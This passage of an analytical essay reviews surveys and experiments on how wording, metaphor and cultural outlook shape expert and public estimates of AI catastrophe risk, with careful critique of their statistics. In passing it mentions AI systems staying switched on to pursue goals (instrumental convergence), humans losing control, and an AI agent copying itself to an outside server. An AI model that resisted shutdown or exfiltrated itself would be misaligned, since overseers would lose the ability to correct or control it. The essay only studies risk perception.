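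All these comparisons rest on very few safety researchers. Every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven, so probably only seven of them answered. If one of them had changed an answer by one point, the average would have moved by 0.14. The large differences would probably remain in a bigger sample, but the small ones might not.

Despite the survey's title, none of its nine statements measures respondents' probability of catastrophe. Someone who agrees that the risks are overstated might put the probability at 5% and think the public discussion assumes 50%, or might put it at zero. The survey can therefore link respondents' picture of AI to their attitude to risk, but it can't show how much either would change their p(doom).

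### Does ignorance make experts skeptical?

Field suspects that skeptics often don't know the safety literature. Participants rated their familiarity with several concepts. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar participants were with this concept, the less they thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

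Field's conclusion calls the relationship between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, too weak to be included as a link in the network of beliefs. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The abstract also understates how informed the experts were. It says that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and 37% knew at least a little.

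The comparison based on familiarity with *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, looks more impressive. Only 15% of the people familiar with it thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But at most about 25 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is three or four people. The group probably also included the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed with the off-switch statement, given their average of 1.29. Without those seven, the 15% would rise to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

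The link between familiarity with AI safety research and concern about risk is easier to measure than its cause is to establish. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, as Field suggests. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and someone who joins a safety fellowship will pick up its vocabulary whether or not the ideas are right. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that unfamiliarity with engineering explains high concern just as easily as unfamiliarity with safety research explains low concern.

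Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were Stuart Russell's explanation of alignment fears; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies; and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

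Field treats this result as a sign of robust worldviews that resist new arguments. That seems to conflict with the idea that skeptics mainly lack information, since the reading should then have changed their answers. The experiment is too small to support either explanation strongly. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If only final answers were compared, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. The reading also took less than five minutes, and people who have just rated a statement may repeat their answer to be consistent.

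Better evidence comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the skeptics studied the case for concern at length and hardly changed their estimates. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, however, so machine-learning researchers might respond differently.

Some of Field's participants also gave reasons that more reading about safety might not change. One distrusted a way of forecasting, dismissing a text for extrapolating "naively from a graph" and pointing out that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would eventually require impossibly small ones. Another had a different danger in mind and thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

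### Two wordings, decades apart

The largest surveys of AI researchers test the effect of wording much more clearly. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will surpass humans. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants, the group asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

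Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and they excluded jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

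| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gaps must come from the wording or something that came with it, not from one question reaching more optimistic people. One possible cause is that people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. It is easier to imagine a machine passing any test you set it than running a hospital ward. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that AI could beat experts on most tests and still be bad at the experts' jobs.

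The picture a question brings to mind can therefore shift a forecast by more than the difference between many experts' forecasts. However, this experiment changed how respondents thought about work and did not test the effect of seeing AI as a tool or a species. Some respondents may also have understood "every occupation" as a harder milestone, despite the instructions.

AI Impacts also found an odd pattern in estimates of risk. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Among researchers who answered about the same outcome caused by humans' *inability to control* advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second possibility is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The estimate may have been higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. But many people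 answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a modest difference between two groups can move the median from one to the other.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still uses the 2023 round to describe how researchers' forecasts have shifted. It asks whether the move from 2061 to 2047 reflects learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The habit alone would push the predicted date back by one year every year. Between 2022 and 2023 the date instead moved earlier, and ChatGPT was released in between, so at least some of the change was probably a response to evidence.

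### A panel that answers every few weeks

When a survey recruits new people each time, it is hard to tell whether the answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. To avoid this problem, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The expert panel forecasts in earlier sections come from LEAP. It began with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

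Wording can cause problems even when the questions are precise and the panel is stable. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict which of three scenarios the panel's members would choose in 2030 as closest to reality. Someone who answered 23% might have meant a 23% chance that nearly everyone would choose the rapid scenario, or might have been sure that progress would be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics raised the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

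The AGI forecasts from spring 2026 have a smaller problem of the same kind. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to beating "the top human performance", a higher bar that should be reached later.

Background information can influence answers too. Panelists saw an estimate that generative AI had recently assisted 2% of Americans' working time before they forecast the share for 2030. The median expert predicted 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% estimate gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The experts might have answered differently if they had seen the midpoint of that range, 4.1%.

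### How the three groups differ

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first surveys, though superforecasters expected slightly slower progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The table gives other results from the spring and early summer of 2026.

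| Forecast or opinion | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters are the most confident that AI will cause a serious disaster, but also the most likely to expect it to do good overall. The public expects less capable AI and fewer disasters, but is the least likely to expect a good result. A single scale from optimism to pessimism can't describe these answers. The definition of a disaster also matters, because an event that kills 50 people is much less severe than one that kills a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that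 the median expert gives the latter only a 5% chance by 2100.

The panel's forecasts have also changed over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, participants predicted AI's impact in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them in nine months. We would expect this if the groups had differed partly because they had different information and were responding to the same news. The public's average hardly moved, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

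That news probably included AI systems doing better than expected. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed just over three hours. Todd found that the public had also badly underestimated recent progress, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

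### Does the panel explain why people disagree?

Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. We would expect larger gaps if people mainly adopted the views of their profession. Field also found academics and industry staff fairly close together, but the safety researchers in that survey stood out. LEAP's four categories don't separate safety researchers from other experts.

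Most of the disagreement is therefore within professions, and it is large. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

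Suppose one forecaster's best guess is 10% and another's is 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, meaning they typically expect to be off by about that much. The average variance within each person's forecast is 5², or 25. The two best guesses are each 5 points from their average of 15%, so the variance between people is also 25, and the split is even. With that much uncertainty, neither forecaster should be very surprised if the other turns out to be right. The 51% covers all sources of difference between people's forecasts, including framing, information and trust, and the calculation can't separate them.

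Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to identify the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. The explanations can show which arguments accompany which forecasts, but not whether a panelist arrived at the argument or the forecast first. The same was true of the 2022 tournament.

One dispute in the explanations is partly about framing. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI, respondents who gave AI a large share saw it as so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Someone who sees AI as a technology that will be part of everything, as electricity is, could therefore report a higher AI risk than someone who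 pictures a separate agent, just because they would count more disasters as AI-related.

Silver's scale comes close to a direct measure of which part of history people compare AI with. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, so the two groups chose nearly the same mix of precedents. But the scale measures the size of a change, and someone could expect AI to matter as much as the rise of humans while thinking of it as a tool. It would be useful to check whether panelists who give the top level a higher probability also think catastrophe is more likely.

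Disagreement about the pace of AI progress seems to explain only part of the range of risk estimates. The median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. So two people who otherwise reasoned like the median expert could differ fivefold if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The skeptics and the concerned differed about 170-fold after their discussions, though their estimates were for existential catastrophe by 2100.

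*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey, found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would change the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This finding is about economics, not extinction, but the 2022 tournament suggested something similar about risk, since its most and least worried participants made nearly the same short-run forecasts.

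The typical panelist expects institutions to limit the effects of even very capable AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert predicted a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. But even under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because they blamed those deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems.

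## Experiments that change the metaphor or the wording

Surveys and discussions between people who disagree can link metaphors for AI to risk estimates, but they can't show whether the metaphor changed the estimate. Researchers can test this by randomly giving people different descriptions of the same thing and comparing their answers. Most such experiments have been about politics, though a few recent ones are about AI. The results suggest that changing the metaphor usually has a small effect, and that people respond more to a text's content than to its imagery.

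### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

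The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. They said they would capture the beast and cage or kill it, and would find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Gentner's account of analogy implies that readers carry such relations over from a metaphor, so they should treat crime in the same way. As predicted, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

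Four more experiments, with people recruited online, explored when the metaphor works:

| Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | What people did | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence, one word | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Not in the report, but people first gave a synonym for the word | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| Opening sentence, one word | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
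| Last sentence, one word | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so the metaphor seemed to influence people only when they read it before the other information. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor changes how people interpret later ambiguous phrases, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened".

The third row matters most for AI because the metaphor in that experiment changed what people wanted to find out. If how researchers picture AI determines which dangers they study, a small initial effect could grow over the years.

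Thibodeau and Boroditsky also compared the metaphor's effect with that of political affiliation. In two of the experiments, changing one word shifted the share of answers favoring enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans and other participants differed by only about 8. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies.

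### A failed replication and a disputed answer

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with three changes. Some participants read that crime was a "problem", which let the researchers compare both metaphors with plainer language. Some read a version without phrases like "defense systems", which might reinforce the metaphor. In two of the four experiments, participants ranked the policies before reading anything.

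The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. But reading about crime moved participants toward enforcement, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues gave people a score of 0 if their top two policies were both reforms and 2 if both were enforcement. After reading, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans.

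Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, was to blame. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. They therefore reclassified it as reform, reanalysed the part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment that used their original text, and ran a new experiment. With the policy reclassified, people who had read about a beast chose enforcement about 5 percentage points more often in both datasets.

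Under the old classification, the combined data had shown an effect in the opposite direction. A result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile, even if they had a good reason to reclassify it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test with only two options, street patrols and school reform. Patrols were favored by 61% of those who read about a beast and 53% of those who read about a virus. This supports a real effect, but with 521 participants the gap was barely statistically significant, and it was less than half the size of the original one. Political affiliation also now made a bigger difference than the metaphor, reversing the earlier finding. Republicans differed from other participants by 10 to 20 points, while the metaphor moved people by 5 to 7.

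Thibodeau and Boroditsky made the good objection that "problem", the word used in the plainer version, isn't neutral. People rated it 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime seem, compared with about 80 for "beast" and "virus". An experiment on AI would have the same difficulty if it used "AI is a technology" as the neutral alternative to "AI is a new species", because "technology" also brings its own set of past cases to mind.

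### What 91 studies show together

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Burgers had also worked on the failed replication. Every study compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so the 2011 crime study, which only compared two metaphors with each other, didn't qualify.

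On average, the metaphorical messages moved people 0.11 standard deviations towards the position the metaphor implied, which is very little. If you picked at random one person who had read the metaphorical message and one who had read the message without the metaphor, the first would be closer to that position about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

The average combines a very small effect for metaphorical words (0.04) with a larger one for metaphorical concepts (0.22). Calling politics a "battle" is an example of a metaphorical word. An article uses a metaphorical concept when it covers an election as a game, reporting mainly who is ahead, even if it contains no sporting terms. Seeing AI as a species or a market is also a metaphorical concept, so the larger figure is probably the better guide. However, an article about who is ahead in the polls also contains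 different facts from one about tax policy, and some of the larger effect may come from those facts.

Effects were also larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10). A probability of catastrophe is a belief, so a framing might move it more than it moves people's approval of AI. But only 23 of the studies measured beliefs, and those beliefs included judgements such as who was to blame for something. The effects in the whole literature may also be smaller than they look, because the average was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations and other work, though that gap could be chance.

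Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing more broadly. They call framing powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always redescribe an issue for themselves.

### Describing AI as if it were human

The closest test of metaphor in writing about AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Critics have long argued that anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to something that isn't human, misleads the public about AI. The researchers tested whether it changes people's views.

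The researchers took excerpts from published articles, some about large language models and some about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. They edited each set into two packets of seven or eight pages, one that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. For example, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" in one packet, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The unsettling fact appears in both, as a test of wording requires.

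Between January and May 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 900 Americans to one of these four packets or to a fifth, which contained unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They discarded the answers of people who did badly on a reading test, leaving 815, of whom 97 had read the risk packet. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm
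- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

Hou and colleagues calculated 13 outcomes from the answers. They assessed each with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers.

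The question about losing control is the closest to p(doom), but the evidence on it is weaker than the total suggests. The data favoured no effect for recommendation systems but were inconclusive for language models. The language-model packets are the more relevant test, because an article about film recommendations gives readers little reason to think about an AI takeover, however it is worded.

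After reading the risk packet, participants were much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The second result is less certain because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. Any difference between the two sets of questions could therefore look like a change of mind. Comparisons between packets don't have this problem, since all the groups answered the same questions. Even articles about catastrophe produced no clear change in views about losing control of AI.

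Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results fit that conclusion, but the risk packet doesn't fully separate substance from style, because one passage compares AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons, which is both an analogy and a warning.

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading. Those who had read the risk packet described the chatbot in somewhat more human terms the second time. The researchers call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they call evidence with a slightly larger Bayes factor weak. If the effect is real, it suggests that fear of AI can also lead people to talk about it as a creature. A survey would then find a correlation between fear and the species framing even if the framing had caused none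 of the fear.

Studies that collect the public's own metaphors, such as Cheng and colleagues' *From tools to thieves* (2025), which Hou and colleagues cite, show what people compare AI with. But they raise the same question of causal direction, because someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the comparison, or may have chosen the comparison out of distrust.

### Independence is more alarming than feelings

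Calling AI a creature suggests at least two things, that it acts for itself and that it feels. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated these ideas in four experiments with 2,702 participants. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

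Sentience led people to attribute a mind to the AI, and to extend moral concern to AIs in general, more than autonomy did. Autonomy had a larger effect on how threatening AI seemed, while the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. This fits Field's survey, in which experts' answers about AI welfare were only weakly related to their other beliefs. It also fits Ngo's argument for taking the species comparison seriously, which relies on AI systems pursuing their own goals, not on their having experiences.

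People who read about one autonomous AI came to see AI in general as more threatening, but autonomy had no effect on the policies they supported. The descriptions were also literal accounts of what an AI could do, not metaphors, and learning that an AI governs itself is a reason to consider it more dangerous.

### An evening at Harvard

All these experiments measured attitudes or choices, but Kestin and Soares (2026) asked for something close to p(doom) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

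About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The question didn't specify a date by which this would happen, and people chose from seven probability ranges.

The median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range. Of the others, 29 moved up and six moved down, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved the most:

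| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two of the ten, and the other eight didn't change their answers. That is too little evidence to conclude that experts found the case unconvincing. There is better evidence that people more familiar with the topic changed their estimates less. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

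The study still has several limitations. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. No comparison group answered the survey twice without hearing the talk, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5% when AI Impacts asked them a similar question in 2023. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

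If the pattern is real, it looks much like what Bayes' rule recommends. People should adjust their estimates when they hear a new argument, but not when they hear one they have already taken into account. For a newcomer who started at 50%, a rise of 12 points corresponds to evidence about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. But people who know the arguments well may also resist changing their estimates because they have become attached to a position or to colleagues who share it, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't isolate the effect of a framing, because the audience heard an entire case for concern along with replies to objections.

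### Could a metaphor explain the gap between experts?

In the first crime experiment, the odds of an enforcement answer were about 2.2 times as high with the beast metaphor as with the virus metaphor. In the two-option experiment of 2015, the ratio was about 1.4. If a metaphor raised someone's odds of an AI catastrophe by the same factors, an estimate of 2% would become about 4.4% or 2.7%. After eight weeks of discussion, the median odds of the skeptics and the concerned still differed about 200-fold. Effects on policy choices may be a poor guide to effects on small probabilities, but one metaphor would need a far larger effect than these to explain most of that gap.

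Changes in how researchers ask a question have had much larger effects. Examples include the list of rare events in the 2022 tournament and AI Impacts' choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations. Anyone comparing two people's estimates should therefore check how each person was asked before looking for a difference in their metaphors.

One reading is very little exposure, though. Someone who works in AI safety may hear AI compared with a new species for years, from people they respect and alongside detailed arguments, while a colleague elsewhere hears it compared with electricity. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects their single session missed. Metaphors may also influence views of AI more than views of crime. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence people only when people need them to understand a subject, and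 most people already have a clear idea of crime.

That theory gives less reason to expect an effect on experts, who have other ways to understand AI. Experts have also usually thought about the question before, whereas many members of the public have no settled estimate. So the experiments could understate the influence of framings that people have held for years and still overstate how much one new metaphor would change an expert's estimate.

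### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned AI experts to different framings and then asked them for a probability. Field's reading test came closest, but its texts made different arguments and participants rated statements instead of giving probabilities.

A better experiment would first ask experts for the probability of a precisely defined event, such as AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Some weeks later, everyone would read the same facts about current AI systems, but the text would open by presenting AI as a new species for some and as a tool for others. Half of each group would also read about past cases that fit their framing, such as the extinction of the mammoths for the species group and the slow spread of electricity for the tool group. Everyone would then estimate the probability again.

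If estimates changed only among experts who had read the past cases, the experts would be responding to evidence, or at least to a reference class, and not to the metaphor. If the opening alone changed estimates, that would be the first of the four signs that framing drives them. The researchers could test for another sign by asking each expert how much a particular future event, such as an AI agent copying itself to an outside server, would change their estimate. The two framings might affect how experts interpret new events even if they don't affect current estimates.

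Such a study would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the average that Brugman and colleagues found. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with 2,778 participants, was just big enough. If researchers also had an earlier estimate from each person, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, they would need only about 470 people per group. With the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which started with 339 experts, researchers could reliably detect only a larger effect.

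Even a large study of experts would only test whether a single reading can change habits of thought formed over years. Researchers could test longer exposure to a framing with people who are just entering the field. An introductory course on AI safety could randomly assign students to reading lists that cover the same material but start from different framings, then ask for their estimates over the following year. The newcomers at Harvard changed their answers most, so a lasting effect of framing should be easiest to find among students new to the field.

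## Metaphor and cultural outlook in earlier technology disputes

Researchers have studied disputes over nuclear power, nanotechnology and climate change for much longer than disputes over AI. They have found that a person's outlook on society influences which dangers they take seriously, though the effect is usually modest. In law and policy, some comparisons seem to have influenced decisions about new technologies, but this is hard to prove.

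### Fear and the ideal society

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people tend to see danger in whatever threatens the way of life they prefer. They called disputes about risk part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society". Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that their theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. *Group* is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. *Grid* is how much rank, sex, age and similar categories determine what a person may do.

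Suppose scientists warn that a factory is poisoning a river. Someone who values self-reliance and free markets has a reason to doubt them, because the warning could lead to restrictions on business. Someone who respects hierarchy may hear the warning as an attack on the competence of the people in charge. Someone who already blames industry for inequality will find it easy to believe. These worldviews, unlike those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, concern how society should work.

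Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, built the first questionnaires from surveys in San Francisco and Oakland, with a separate scale for each way of life. A person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, so it was unclear which risks they would be expected to fear. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues instead used two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

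The survey statements suit American politics, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly in other countries. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2020) found that neither family of questionnaires was consistently better at predicting which way a worldview pushes people's judgements.

### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test case for Kahan's group because few people had an opinion to defend. In December 2006, more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. Everyone read a short definition, and about 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments,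 and another on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles.

Participants then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, and whether the difference was slight or large. The table gives average answers on a four-point scale, where a higher number means a more favourable view.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
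| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The overall average hardly differed between people who had read the paragraphs and people who hadn't, but those who had were more divided along cultural lines. If everyone had agreed on what the information implied, both sides would have shifted in the same direction under Bayes' rule. The two sides must have read it differently or cared about different parts of it.

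The second possibility matters because the question was not about probability. Someone who cares deeply about privacy could decide that the risks outweigh the benefits while agreeing with everyone else about how likely each harm is. The question therefore can't separate disagreement over facts from disagreement over values, although Kahan describes the result as a conflict over facts.

The effect was also smaller than some accounts suggest. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports the experiment. In summarising it, Kahan reports that 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians judged the benefits greater than the risks without the information, compared with 86% and 23% respectively with it. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model, and they can't describe the groups as a whole. If only 23% of egalitarian communitarians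 had judged the benefits greater, the group's average could not have been higher than 2.46, and it was 2.57. The predictions were presumably for hypothetical people with stronger cultural values than the typical member of each group. The actual averages differed by only 0.16 points between the two conditions, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as statistically significant.

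A second finding is at least as useful for thinking about AI. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology rated its benefits above its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Cultural outlook may explain both the familiar group's knowledge and their optimism, since individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Learning about nanotechnology does not seem to be the reason for the optimism, because the paragraphs did not make unfamiliar people more favourable on average. The familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly explain.

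Cultural outlook could similarly explain the link in Field's survey between knowing AI safety research and worrying about AI. But the nanotechnology result doesn't show that knowledge has no effect, since reading two paragraphs teaches people much less than years of study.

### How much does outlook explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought researchers had greatly exaggerated the influence of worldviews. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), he asked 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, to rate 51 risks from 0 to 100. Dake's worldview scales accounted for an average of 3.4% of the variation in their ratings. Earlier studies, mostly European, had found about 5%, and correcting for imprecise questionnaires raised that only to about 7%. In a French sample of 1,022 people, Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris found that cultural outlook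 explained at most 6%.

The people in Fresno differed more in how they rated risks in general. Their average ratings of other risks and social problems, combined with their trust in officials and their satisfaction with everyday life, accounted for 48% of the variation. Adding the worldview scales raised that figure by less than one percentage point. Similarly, people in the 2022 forecasting tournament who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others.

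*Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, a meta-analysis covering 15,660 people, found that egalitarians perceived more environmental risk (a correlation of 0.25), while hierarchists and individualists perceived less (−0.18 and −0.17). These relationships are weak, accounting for about 6%, 3% and 3% of the variation, but they run in the direction predicted by Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk. Sjöberg's conclusion that the theory "simply is wrong" therefore seems too strong.

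*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016) found that values, ideologies, worldviews and political orientation predicted belief in climate change better than education or experience of extreme weather did.

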